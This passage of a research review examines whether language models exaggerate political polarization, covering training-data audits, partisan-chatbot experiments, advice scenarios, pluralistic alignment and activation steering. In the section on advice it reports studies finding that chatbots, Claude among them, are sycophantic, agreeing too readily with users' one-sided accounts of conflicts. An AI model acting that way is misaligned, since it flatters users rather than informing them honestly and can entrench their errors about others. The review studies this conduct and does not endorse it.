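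According to *The Neutral Mask* (2026), such neutrality is shallow, and post-training leaves the partisan structure inside Llama 3.1 8B intact. The study looked for that structure by training a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe could tell the two parties' tweets apart well. But a model has to distinguish the parties to represent them at all, accurately or not, so to detect exaggeration, researchers would have to compare where the model places ordinary voters with where it places politicians, who are usually further apart than voters.

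### What the training text contains

If models inherit false polarization, their training data should contain it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) provide the most thorough study of politics in open training data in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled roughly 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six datasets used to train Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

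Only about 5 percent of the documents in the web-scale datasets took a side, and left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the two post-training datasets, which contain example conversations and preferred answers, a smaller share of documents was political, but left-leaning documents were 4.5 to 6.3 times as common as right-leaning ones. "The text" and "later training" are therefore not fully separate explanations, since later training also uses politically slanted text.

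Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as immigration and environmental protection, with the models' positions on 239 statements from European voting guides. The correlation averaged 0.88. For Olmo 3, it was already above 0.9 in the base version and changed little at later stages, which suggests that a model's political leaning mostly forms before post-training.

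This finding concerns leaning, and it can't be extended to exaggeration. The position of a dataset on an issue is

(supporting documents − opposing documents) ÷ (supporting documents + opposing documents).

With 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents, the score is 0.2, whether the writers are mild or furious. Two datasets could therefore have the same score even if the two sides were much further apart in one than in the other. The correlation would also still be 0.88 if the models' positions were half as strong.

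The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, even about leaning. Each comparison between a dataset and a model uses only eight issues. The web-scale datasets also correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's positions would probably match a dataset it never saw almost as well as the one it learned from. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't show what changing the data would do.

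An audit for false polarization would need to sort the political documents differently, separating what Democrats and Republicans write about their own views from what they write about each other, and recording how strong a position each document takes. Researchers could then compare both kinds of text with surveys. For example, if 85 percent of Republicans see some good in controlled immigration, researchers could measure what share of Republicans' own posts on the subject does, and what share of Democrats' posts about Republicans acknowledges it. The comparison would show how much exaggeration a model could learn from the documents, and whether it comes mainly from loud members of a party or from its opponents' descriptions.

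### Training models on chosen text

Only an experiment can show that training text causes a model's belief. In an early example, reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) gave two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, further training on left-leaning, right-leaning or centrist text from Reddit or the news. They then measured the models' political leaning with the political compass, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales from −10 to 10.

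Feng and colleagues found that training on left-leaning text generally moved models to the left and training on right-leaning text moved them to the right, but most of the shifts were small. The largest exception was RoBERTa, which moved from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social position by 1.6 points on average, compared with 0.6 for news. Training on text from after Donald Trump's rise left most of the models further from the center than training on text from before it. These scores measure the models' own positions, not their beliefs about other people.

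*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) later gave four small models further training on tweets chosen by engagement and length. One set contained short tweets with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, and the other contained long tweets with none. All the models then went through the same instruction training.

Training on the popular tweets made the models worse. Llama 3 8B answered 57 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly after training on the popular tweets and 72 percent after training on the unpopular ones. The models also did worse on long documents and safety tests. On a personality questionnaire, Llama 3 scored 47 for narcissism and 76 for psychopathy after the popular tweets, compared with 22 and 40 after the unpopular ones.

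These personality scores describe how the model says it would act, not how it thinks other people act, so they don't directly show that engagement-selected text makes a model see people as nastier. They are also erratic. The psychopathy score was lower after training on an even mix of popular and unpopular tweets than on unpopular tweets alone, and it was only 2 before any of this training. Tweet length may also be partly responsible for the scores. Xing and colleagues tested popularity separately from length and found that popularity had the larger effect on the science questions, but they don't report that comparison for personality.

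*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is more relevant to post-training because it tests what happens when models learn to please an audience. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote campaign messages, sales pitches and social media posts, then trained on the versions that most of an audience of 20 simulated people preferred. The share of Qwen's campaign messages that contained populist rhetoric rose from 27 to 30 percent, and the share with disinformation rose from 6 to 7 percent. Llama's campaign messages changed similarly. The share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen but fell for Llama.

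The models could learn to write more divisive messages without coming to believe that voters are more divided. In one version of the training, they also learned to predict what each audience member thought of the messages, so they may well have picked up beliefs about voters, but El and Zou didn't test whether they had. GPT-4o-mini simulated the audience, and if its voters were caricatures, the models would have learned to appeal to exaggerated versions of real voters.

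### Teaching a model what people are like

The experiment that comes closest to testing for inherited beliefs about people is in *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026), though it does not concern political parties. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3 32B on four sets of invented articles, reports and forum threads about how people use AI chatbots. All four sets described the same jobs and tasks, but each gave users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own goals fairly, or just getting the task done.

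Afterward, Kumar and colleagues asked the models what share of chatbot users have each motive. The estimates moved toward what the documents described, and they still differed when the prompt included a warning that the model had just learned something false. The answers of the model trained on documents about exploitative users also showed less trust in people in general. That model attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for the other models. Most of these results also held for a version of Olmo 3.

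When documents about exploitative users made up only 1 percent of the additional training text, the model agreed with the documents' claims 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after ordinary web text alone. The same share of a model's entire training data might have less effect, because text that comes last in training can have an unusually large influence.

Kumar and colleagues also compared stages of Olmo's training. According to an early version, with just enough extra training to hold a conversation, users mostly want to complete tasks, while according to the final version, they mostly want to advance their own goals. This is a rare direct sign that post-training can change a model's beliefs about people, although neither answer concerns how divided people are.

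The experiment shows that false descriptions of a group can give a model false estimates about that group. A model could therefore plausibly learn false beliefs about what Republicans want by training on Democrats' posts about them. But the experiment's documents stated outright that most users exploit others, and usually presented this as an established finding. Engagement selection works less directly, because honest posts mislead a model only if it treats their writers as typical of their party.

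*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models can absorb a belief from sentences in which someone reacts to events in a way that implies it. The effect was 14 to 23 points in six models and barely changed when the researchers removed the test items that most resembled the training sentences. However, these models absorbed the speaker's belief, and it would be a further step for a model to conclude that most people share it.

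### The missing experiment

None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, trains a model on engagement-selected text and then measures what it believes about typical people. Existing methods could easily be combined to do this. Researchers would need to survey Democrats and Republicans who also agree to share what they write. They could build several training sets from that writing, matched in length and political topic, and train a copy of the same base model on each.

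| Training text | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The same amount from every person, about their own views | Baseline: every member of a party counts equally |
| As much from each person as they normally post, about their own views | The effect of unequal posting |
| Only the posts with the most likes and replies, about the writers' own views | The effect of engagement |
| The same amount from every person, about the other party's views | The effect of false descriptions of opponents |

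The main practical difficulty is getting political posts from most people. At about 30 tokens each, the tweets in Pew's Twitter study would total 33 million tokens, not far below the 43 million that Kumar and colleagues used for each model. But so few of the users wrote about politics that most would contribute almost nothing to the baseline. Researchers could instead pay everyone in the survey to write a few paragraphs about each issue, then repeat or leave out people's paragraphs to match how often they really post. The first two sets would then have the same writing style and differ only in the mixture of people.

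After training, each model would estimate both parties' answers to the survey and simulate party members. Some of the questions should cover issues that the training text never mentions, to test whether the model has learned that partisans are extreme in general or only memorized what they say about particular topics. All the models would then go through the same post-training and answer again. In Xing and colleagues' study, even ten times as much instruction training didn't fully undo the damage from training on popular tweets, but beliefs about groups could be easier or harder to correct.

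If the model estimated that the parties were further apart after training on unequal posting than after the baseline, that would be the first causal evidence for the inheritance argument. If the difference appeared only with the text about opponents, that would suggest false descriptions were the cause, and adding more posts by moderates might do little good. If the estimates stayed the same while the simulated partisans became more extreme, the text would have changed how the model simulates partisans but not what it can report about them.

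Even a clear result would show only that such text can cause false polarization, not that it did so in the models people use now. To test that, researchers would have to train models from scratch, with and without the suspect text. They could do this at a small scale with open datasets such as the one used to train Olmo 3. For example, they could train two small models on the same web pages, but include a smaller share of political posts by the most frequent writers in one model's data. The difference between the models' estimates would show how much of the exaggeration those posts cause.

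## Experiments in which people talk to a model about the other side

A model that exaggerates how far apart the parties are could still make its users' beliefs more accurate, because many people exaggerate even more. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tested this in one of the five studies in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*. They preregistered all five, which included 3,960 Democrats and Republicans in total. In most of the studies, people had a short conversation with a chatbot that played a member of the other party.

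### Ten minutes on the environment

In the study that measured accuracy, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans rated six statements about the environment, such as "My purchase habits are affected by my concern for our environment." The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Participants also guessed how a typical member of the other party would answer. They then spent ten minutes asking a bot about that party's views on environmental policy and guessed again.

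The bot was GPT-4o with a short prompt to answer as an American consumer who identifies with the other party. The prompt contained no positions, so the bot's answers came from the model's own assumptions about the party. Lira Luttges and colleagues also had the bots answer the six questions.

| | Republicans' average | Democrats' average | Gap | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own answers | 3.73 | 4.15 | 0.42 | 1 |
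| The other party's guesses | 2.16 | 3.96 | 1.80 | 4.3 |
| Bots | 3.08 | 4.58 | 1.49 | 3.5 |

Both bots were more extreme than the people they represented. The ratios are so high partly because the parties barely differ on these questions, but the gap between the bots is still more than a point wider than the real gap on a five-point scale.

Democrats' guesses were even further off. They thought the average Republican disagreed with the statements, when the average Republican mildly agreed. Their guesses missed by 1.49 standard deviations, while the Republican bot missed by 0.61. After the conversation, the average Democrat's error fell from 1.68 points to 1.05.

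### When a biased guide helps

Lira Luttges and colleagues conclude that a guide can be wrong and still help if it is "less wrong than the learner." A simple model shows when this holds. Suppose that a person moves their guess a fraction *w* of the way toward the model's position. Then

new error = (1 − *w*) × person's error + *w* × model's error,

where an error is positive if the guess is too high and negative if it is too low.

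| The model's error, compared with the person's | Effect of moving toward the model |
|---|---|
| Smaller | The guess always improves |
| Larger, in the same direction | The guess always gets worse |
| Larger, in the opposite direction | The guess improves if the person doesn't move too far |

Most Democrats in the study were in the first row. Someone who guessed 2.16 for Republicans would get closer to the true 3.73 by moving any distance toward the bot's 3.08. But a Democrat who had guessed 3.5 would be in the second row, and moving toward the bot's number would make that guess less accurate.

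The second row describes the main danger with false polarization, because people and models often err in the same direction. A model that exaggerates moderately would help people with a badly distorted picture of the other party and mislead people with a fairly accurate one. It could also improve beliefs about issues that people badly misjudge and worsen beliefs about ones they understand well.

To apply the rule, a developer has to know how wrong the users are. Surveys can measure this, and models may be able to estimate it in some cases where survey data is missing. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* reports that Claude and Llama predicted how willing people think others in their country are to act on climate change. Given only the country's name, the models were off by an average of 7 to 8 percentage points. Adding the real level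 of willingness to the prompt made the predictions more accurate.

### Why Republicans improved too

The Republicans in the study seem to contradict the rule. Their average guess about Democrats was off by only 0.24 standard deviations, while the Democratic bot was off by 0.56, so they should have had little to learn from it. Yet they also became more accurate.

Part of the answer is that the two errors had opposite directions. Republicans thought Democrats cared slightly less about the environment than they do, and the bot made Democrats seem too concerned. This is the third row of the table. The guess improves as long as

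*w* < 2 × person's error ÷ (person's error + model's error),

ignoring the signs. With errors of 0.19 and 0.43 points, *w* has to be below 0.61. So a Republican with the average guess could move more than halfway toward the bot and still end up closer to the truth.

The main reason is that individual Republicans' errors mostly canceled out in the average guess. Lira Luttges and colleagues scored each person's accuracy separately, which gives a different result.

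| | Error of the average guess | Average person's error before | Average person's error after | Bot's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, about Republicans | 1.57 | 1.68 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Republicans, about Democrats | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 |

The average Republican was off by 0.70 points and the bot by 0.43, so the bot was more accurate than most Republicans.

The bot did not help everyone. If Republicans' guesses roughly followed a bell curve, about a third started out closer to the truth than the bot was. About a sixth had guessed between the truth and the bot's position, so any move toward the bot took them further from the truth. A lower average error can hide these losses.

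The bot may not have caused the Republicans' improvement. This study had no comparison group, so people may have done better partly because they had just spent ten minutes thinking about the subject. Accuracy improved more when the bot's messages were closer in meaning to the six statements among Democrats (a correlation of 0.19), but not among Republicans (−0.04). Lira Luttges and colleagues advise more caution about the gains in accuracy than about the changes in feeling, which they tested in randomized experiments.

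The bots' scores may also not match what participants heard. The researchers calculated the scores from next-word probabilities, which can differ a lot from what a model expresses in other ways. In conversation, the Republican bot could sound quite moderate. In a later study, for example, it told one participant that protecting the environment is important but has to be balanced with economic growth and jobs. The researchers coded 46 percent of the party bots' messages as contradicting a stereotype of the party and only 1.5 percent as confirming one. A Democrat who heard mostly such moderate messages may have gotten a more accurate picture of Republicans than the bot's score of 3.08 suggests.

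### Warmer feelings, for a while

Participants also rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In the study on accuracy, these ratings rose by 5.1 points among Democrats and 3.5 among Republicans. About half of each group gave higher ratings than before, and most of the others did not change theirs.

The next experiment added control groups. It randomly assigned 679 Democrats to talk to a Republican bot about environmental policy, debate a bot about whether cats or dogs are better, or play the video game Space Invaders. Afterward, those who had talked to the Republican bot rated Republicans at 29 on average, compared with 17 in the other two groups. Chatting with a polite program therefore can't explain the difference. Kindness is not a good explanation either, because a model scored the cats-and-dogs bot as slightly more empathetic than the Republican one.

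In another experiment, 1,069 Democrats and Republicans talked with a bot for five minutes, then had to choose between a three-minute conversation with a real member of the other party and three minutes of writing about their own death. Of those who had discussed immigration with a bot from the other party, 67 percent chose the conversation, compared with 61 percent of those who had debated cats and dogs. The difference is statistically significant, but the true effect could be very small.

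The new prompt in that experiment also told the bot to be warm, tell stories, acknowledge what is reasonable about the other side and admit where its own side gets things wrong. These instructions would make almost any partisan easier to talk to, so the result is weaker evidence of what happens when a model speaks from its own picture of a party.

Most of the added warmth faded within a week. In the last study, with 1,104 Democrats, talking to a Republican bot for five minutes raised warmth by 9.8 points compared with talking to the cats-and-dogs bot. A week later, the difference was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero in the planned analysis. An analysis of ranks, which better suits the many ratings near zero, suggests that about a fifth of the effect remained. The researchers did not check whether beliefs about Republicans also reverted, so it is unknown how long the gain in accuracy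 lasts.

A bot's main advantage may be that people are more willing to talk to it than to a real opponent. Another of the studies measured how many minutes people would spend writing about their own death to avoid a three-minute political conversation. The average was 9.7 minutes if the partner was a real opponent and 5.1 if it was a bot. But the medians were 3.4 and 3.0, so a minority who strongly wanted to avoid real opponents accounted for most of the difference in averages.

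Reading the real survey results might have corrected people's beliefs as well as conversation did, but none of the control groups did this. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025) compared chatbots with paid human persuaders and a written text on immigration policy. All three reduced polarization by about 10 percentage points. That experiment concerned people's own positions rather than their beliefs about the other side, but its result is a reason for tests of chatbots to include a control group that reads a text.

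The style of a conversation can matter as well as the information in it. In *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, Hruschka and Appel (2026) had bots argue against 1,035 participants' most polarized views, and receptive bots improved feelings toward opponents more than the other bots did. So a bot can make people like the other party better without teaching them anything true about it.

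Researchers could also make the bot more accurate instead of relying on users being more wrong than it is. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest adjusting bots to match survey data. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) built a bot that speaks for international students in discussions among students from the host country. It draws on transcripts of sessions that the international students held among themselves, as well as on the model's picture of them.

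### Bots with unexpected opinions

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) assigned opinions to their bots instead of having the model generate a partisan's views. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to state their position on an issue of their choice. Participants then each exchanged up to four messages with GPT-4.1, which spoke for either their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with their position.

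Before and after the conversation, participants rated how strongly each party would agree with their statement, from 0 to 100. Their initial ratings put the parties 49.5 points apart on average. The table shows the effects relative to talking with a bot that spoke for the participant's own party and agreed.

| Bot | Perceived distance between the parties | Warmth toward the other party (0–100) | Satisfaction with the conversation (1–5) |
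|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agrees | −9.6 | +4.3 | −0.3 |
| Own party, disagrees | −4.6 | +0.9 (not significant) | −0.8 |
| Other party, disagrees | about −1 (not significant) | +2.3 | −0.7 |

Kim, Seckin and colleagues also told the disagreeing bots, but not the others, about false polarization. They explained in the prompt that people overestimate how much they agree with their own party and underestimate how much they agree with the other one, and they asked the bots to change this misperception. They did this partly to keep the bots from being too accommodating.

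The paragraph telling bots to correct the misperception doesn't seem to have had much effect by itself. Bots from the other party that had this paragraph but disagreed barely changed how far apart people thought the parties were. The largest effect came from bots from the other party that agreed, even though they didn't have the paragraph. This isn't a clean test, because every disagreeing bot had the paragraph, and without it people might have come away seeing a wider gap. But a single opponent who agreed seems to have been more convincing than a bot instructed to correct the misperception.

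A smaller perceived distance between the parties may not be more accurate. The researchers assigned the bots' opinions at random, so each bot began by agreeing or disagreeing "from the viewpoint of many" members of its party, whether or not many members held that view. The participants had written their own statements, so no survey could show what the parties think of them. Suppose Republicans would rate a statement at 20 on average and a Democrat guesses 25. A Republican bot that agrees with the statement might raise the guess to 36, which would reduce perceived polarization but make the guess less accurate.

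Lira Luttges and colleagues' smaller study is better evidence on whether a model misleads people, because it compares participants' guesses with survey answers. Kim, Seckin and colleagues' experiment mainly shows how easily a bot's assigned opinion can change what people believe about a whole party. A bot with a caricatured opinion might influence people just as much, although it would surprise them less.

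These effects also mostly faded. When 1,627 of the participants answered again at least four weeks later, the differences in warmth had disappeared. People who had talked to a member of the other party who agreed with them still saw the parties as 3.6 points closer together, but this could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. The clearest lasting effect was that people who had talked to a disagreeing member of their own party still placed that party further from themselves.

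Participants were most satisfied with the bot that spoke for their own party and agreed with them, which is also the least likely to correct a false belief about opponents. They also trusted AI less after the other three kinds of conversation, and trust affects how far people move toward a model's position (the *w* in the rule above).

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the other party and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. The conversation changed their views 28 percent less than those of people who saw no such message. If this carries over to beliefs about political opponents, distrust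 would weaken the influence of accurate models as well as misleading ones.

### Advice in ordinary use

Outside experiments, people are more likely to ask a chatbot for advice than to ask it to play a Republican. They may ask how to raise a political subject with a relative, or what voters will accept. The answer can depend on assumptions built into the model about what the other side believes, even if the answer includes no numbers.

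No published study appears to have tested whether exaggerated beliefs about political opponents worsen a model's advice on dealing with them. The closest evidence from real use is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which analyzed a random sample of 1 million conversations. About 6 percent asked for personal guidance, and 12 percent of those, or roughly 4,500 conversations, concerned relationships. Politics was not among the study's nine categories, so an argument with an uncle about immigration would probably be counted under relationships.

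Anthropic found sycophancy, which means agreeing too readily with the user, in 9 percent of all guidance conversations and 25 percent of those about relationships. One common form was agreeing that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back, compared with 9 percent when they did not. Newer Claude models did better when tested on continuing conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic.

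A sycophantic model repeats what the user already believes about an opponent. This differs from false polarization, in which the model has an exaggerated picture of its own. Because a sycophantic model repeats the user's errors, listening to it doesn't correct them, and it may make the user more certain.

In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who received sycophantic advice about a conflict were less willing to repair the relationship than people who received other advice. The difference was 28 percent for hypothetical conflicts and 10 percent in live chats, possibly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to prompt users to consider the other person's view. A model could have the same effect in a political quarrel by failing to bring up the other person's view, even if it had no false beliefs about Democrats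 or Republicans.

Friends and family might correct bad advice, but they may have less chance to if people turn to chatbots instead. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic model. By the end, they were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the model as from people close to them. In Anthropic's sample, 22 percent of people mentioned also looking for support elsewhere.

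Models can help with political conversations without knowing much about the other side. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) had a model suggest wording to people discussing politics online, which improved the conversations. According to the magazine Nautilus, 1,574 people took part and discussed gun control. Each of them was talking to a real opponent, so the model didn't have to guess what that opponent believed.

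Brigham Young University's *Artificial Intelligence and Improving Democratic Skills* describes the university's tools that coach people for difficult political discussions and can build their confidence. If such a tool also played the opponent and made that person too extreme, it would prepare users for a harsher conversation than they are likely to have.

Political professionals commonly use AI, but the effects are just as poorly known. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members, and nearly six in ten said they use AI daily (AAPC, 2026). In a survey of campaign professionals by the newsletter Anchor Change, research was the most common use, at 65 percent. Neither result shows how often consultants rely on a model's guesses about voters rather than on polls. If a model exaggerates how divided voters are, consultants who rely on it might drop a compromise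 that most voters would accept.

An experiment could measure the harm directly. Researchers could recruit people who plan to raise a political subject with someone they know, and give them advice from the same model, with or without real survey results in its prompt. A week later, they could ask each participant and the person they planned to talk to whether they had the conversation and how it went. Anthropic's transcripts don't show this, because they end when the user closes the chat.

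### How a wrong estimate changes the advice

Suppose a Democrat asks a chatbot whether to discuss immigration with a Republican cousin. The plan is to start with something they may both believe, that properly controlled immigration can be good for America. If the cousin agrees, they have a pleasant conversation, which the Democrat values at 1. If not, they have an argument, which costs 2. Avoiding the subject is worth 0. With a probability *p* that the cousin agrees, the expected value of bringing it up is

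*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 2 = 3*p* − 2,

which is positive when *p* is above two-thirds. In the table, the survey result and the Democrats' guess come from More in Common, and the other two estimates are made up.

| Source of the estimate | Republicans who agree | Expected value | Best advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 85% | +0.55 | Bring it up |
| Model that exaggerates somewhat | 70% | +0.10 | Bring it up |
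| Model that exaggerates more | 60% | −0.20 | Avoid it |
| Democrats' average guess | 52% | −0.44 | Avoid it |

A model can make people's beliefs more accurate without improving their decisions. Both models' estimates are closer to the truth than the average Democrat's, but only the first would change that person's decision. The second model's estimate leads to the same bad advice as the Democrat's own guess, and the Democrat may now follow that advice with more confidence because it also came from a chatbot.

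If the loss from an argument were only 0.5, bringing up the subject would be worthwhile whenever *p* is above one-third, and all four estimates would lead to the same good advice. Exaggeration does the most harm when a decision is close or when people have a lot to lose from a bad conversation.

The Democrat also probably knows more about the cousin than about the cousin's party, so a good adviser would ask what the cousin has said about immigration before. A model that treats all Republicans as alike might give advice without this information, based entirely on its estimate for the party.

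An estimate that is too pessimistic is also less likely to be corrected, because the Democrat never has the conversation that would show that the cousin agrees. If the estimate is too optimistic, the Democrat starts an argument and learns that the cousin disagrees.

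## Consequences for steering and pluralistic alignment

A model has to serve users who disagree with each other, and designing it to do so is called pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) describes three ways to do this. Each can fail if the model is wrong about who believes what.

In Overton pluralism, the model presents every reasonable answer to a question. An answer is reasonable if there is some evidence for it or a significant share of people would agree with it. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public considers acceptable. In steerable pluralism, the model faithfully takes on whatever viewpoint the user requests. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

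### One question, two kinds of error

Suppose a poll asks members of two equally large parties what the government should do about the minimum wage. One model exaggerates the difference between the parties. Another understates the disagreement within each party because it always gives that party's most common answer.

| | Real Democrats | Real Republicans | Real public | Model 1: Democrats | Model 1: Republicans | Model 1: public | Model 2: everyone |
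|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it a lot | 40% | 10% | 25% | 76% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Raise it a little | 44% | 40% | 42% | 20% | 10% | 15% | 100% |
| Leave it alone | 14% | 38% | 26% | 4% | 48% | 26% | 0% |
| Abolish it | 2% | 12% | 7% | 0% | 42% | 21% | 0% |

If the models present every answer with at least 20 percent support, the first model leaves out a small raise, which is the most popular answer, and includes abolition, which few people want. The second presents a small raise as the only reasonable view.

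If a user asks for a Republican's opinion, the first model's answer favors abolition 42 percent of the time, although only 12 percent of Republicans want it. Its answers rarely favor a raise, which half of Republicans want. The second model's answers always favor a small raise, whether the user asks for a Republican's opinion or a Democrat's.

The first model's description of the whole public is off by 27 percent, and the second's is off by 58 percent. The same correction can't fix both, because the first obscures an agreement between the parties and the second obscures a disagreement.

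Sorensen and colleagues warn that a list of views can create a false balance, and suggest stating how much support each view has. In the example, that would help only if the first model got its numbers from a real poll, since its own estimate for abolition is three times too high. They also warn that broad labels can hide differences among the people they describe. Distributional pluralism requires someone to choose the population, and for many open-ended questions nobody knows how common each answer is.

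### Whether models cover the views people hold

Several recent benchmarks test Overton pluralism. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), OvertonBench relies on people's judgments of whether a response represents their view. PluralEval collects opinions from real discussions and uses a model to identify which of them a response expresses. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, recommends checking such automated judges against human judgments, especially on perspectives the judge may have little information about.

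Larger models don't always cover more topics than smaller ones. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), which compared model-written book reviews with human ones, the very small OLMo 2 1B generally covered more topics than GPT-4.1. Developers can also train for coverage directly, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model.

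High coverage doesn't rule out false polarization, though. A simple coverage score counts a view once, whether 7 or 42 percent of people hold it. The first model in the example could list all four answers, get a perfect score and still describe Republicans as split between leaving the minimum wage alone and abolishing it.

### Steering with a prompt

The easiest way to steer a model is to describe a viewpoint in the prompt, and this works best for people who fit a stereotype. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested seven models, all since replaced by newer ones. Each persona combined a label with an opinion, and some were unusual, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. The models wrote statements as these personas, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported.

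The prompt stated the opinion outright. With no political label, 91.6 percent of the models' statements supported that opinion. The share was 92.5 percent when the label fit the opinion and 75.9 percent when it clashed, a drop of about 16 percentage points from the result with no label. Clashing labels for race and gender lowered the share by 8 and 6 points, respectively.

Liu, Diab and Fried found in Pew data that 44.5 percent of self-described liberals and conservatives hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. They also found that training on human feedback made models follow personas better overall, but made the statements they generated for a persona up to 58 percent less varied.

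Users can steer a model without meaning to. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a user's stated ideology affected every model's political answers more than any other personal detail. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions that divide the parties. When users didn't introduce themselves, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14 to 43 percent. The measure doesn't show whether the models exaggerated Republican views, because a moderate Republican's answers and a caricature's could both be closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'.

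Prompts can also change more than the user asked for. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) found that political prompts moved models' economic and social positions together. This works for a consistent partisan, but not for someone who is conservative about taxes and liberal about marriage.

### Steering from inside the model

Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and political prompts change them. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) found that liberal and conservative personas reorganize how a model represents common words, mostly in the second half of its layers. Researchers can also change the activations directly by finding a direction that separates liberal from conservative text and shifting the activations along it.

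Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in three older open models. They had the models write statements in the name of 552 American politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They fitted a formula that uses the activations of one small part of the model to predict a score for each politician's voting record. The scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For politicians left out of the fitting, the best predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores.

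To steer a model, they changed its activations at every word:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *σ* × *θ*.

Here *θ* is the direction, *σ* is how much the activations normally vary, and *α* sets the strength, with positive values steering toward conservative text and negative values toward liberal text. Across essays on nine issues, the correlation between *α* and the essay's political slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion. When *α* was above 30 or below −30, the text stopped making sense.

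### Politicians and ordinary voters

A direction learned from politicians may not describe voters. Kim, Evans and Schein showed that their direction also predicts the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. But journalists are not ordinary voters, and the prompts named the outlets, so the predictions could reflect what the models had learned about each outlet's reputation.

Research on politicians' vocabulary gives more reason for doubt. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), a formula based on word pairs from speeches in Congress predicted the slant of television news segments with a correlation of only 0.225. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that only about 14 percent of the users it studied wrote in overtly partisan vocabulary, which suggests that most people don't write like members of Congress. Both studies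 counted words, and methods that read activations may carry over better.

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that separates Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress, then steered the model along it while the model completed sentences. When steered to the right, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed an invented quotation to a Republican congressman. Steering also changed its answers to some nonpolitical questions. Asked where to move, the model suggested cities such as Austin and Portland when steered to the left and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered to the right, but its advice on buying a car hardly changed.

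Tam acknowledges that the direction may not match other meanings of partisanship. The paper gives examples but doesn't count how often steering worked. In one example, the model still argued against repealing Obamacare when steered to the right. *The Neutral Mask* steered the same model along single features, such as one for progressive advocacy, and got balanced text, while the base version produced partisan text under the same steering. How well internal steering works on a post-trained model therefore seems to depend on the method.

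Even if politicians and voters differ along the same direction, a steering strength *α* that fits politicians can be wrong for voters. If Republican legislators average 0.5 and Republican voters average 0.2 on a scale centered at 0, a strength that reproduces the legislators' average would put voters 2.5 times as far from the center as they are. Researchers could fix this by lowering *α* until the model's answers match voters' survey answers.

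Adding the same steering vector to every simulated Republican would still move the party's average without adding variety among its members. A single direction also tends to move opinions on every issue together, while real people often combine liberal and conservative positions. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (Hu, Yang and colleagues) uses several political dimensions because a single axis can mix up different concepts.

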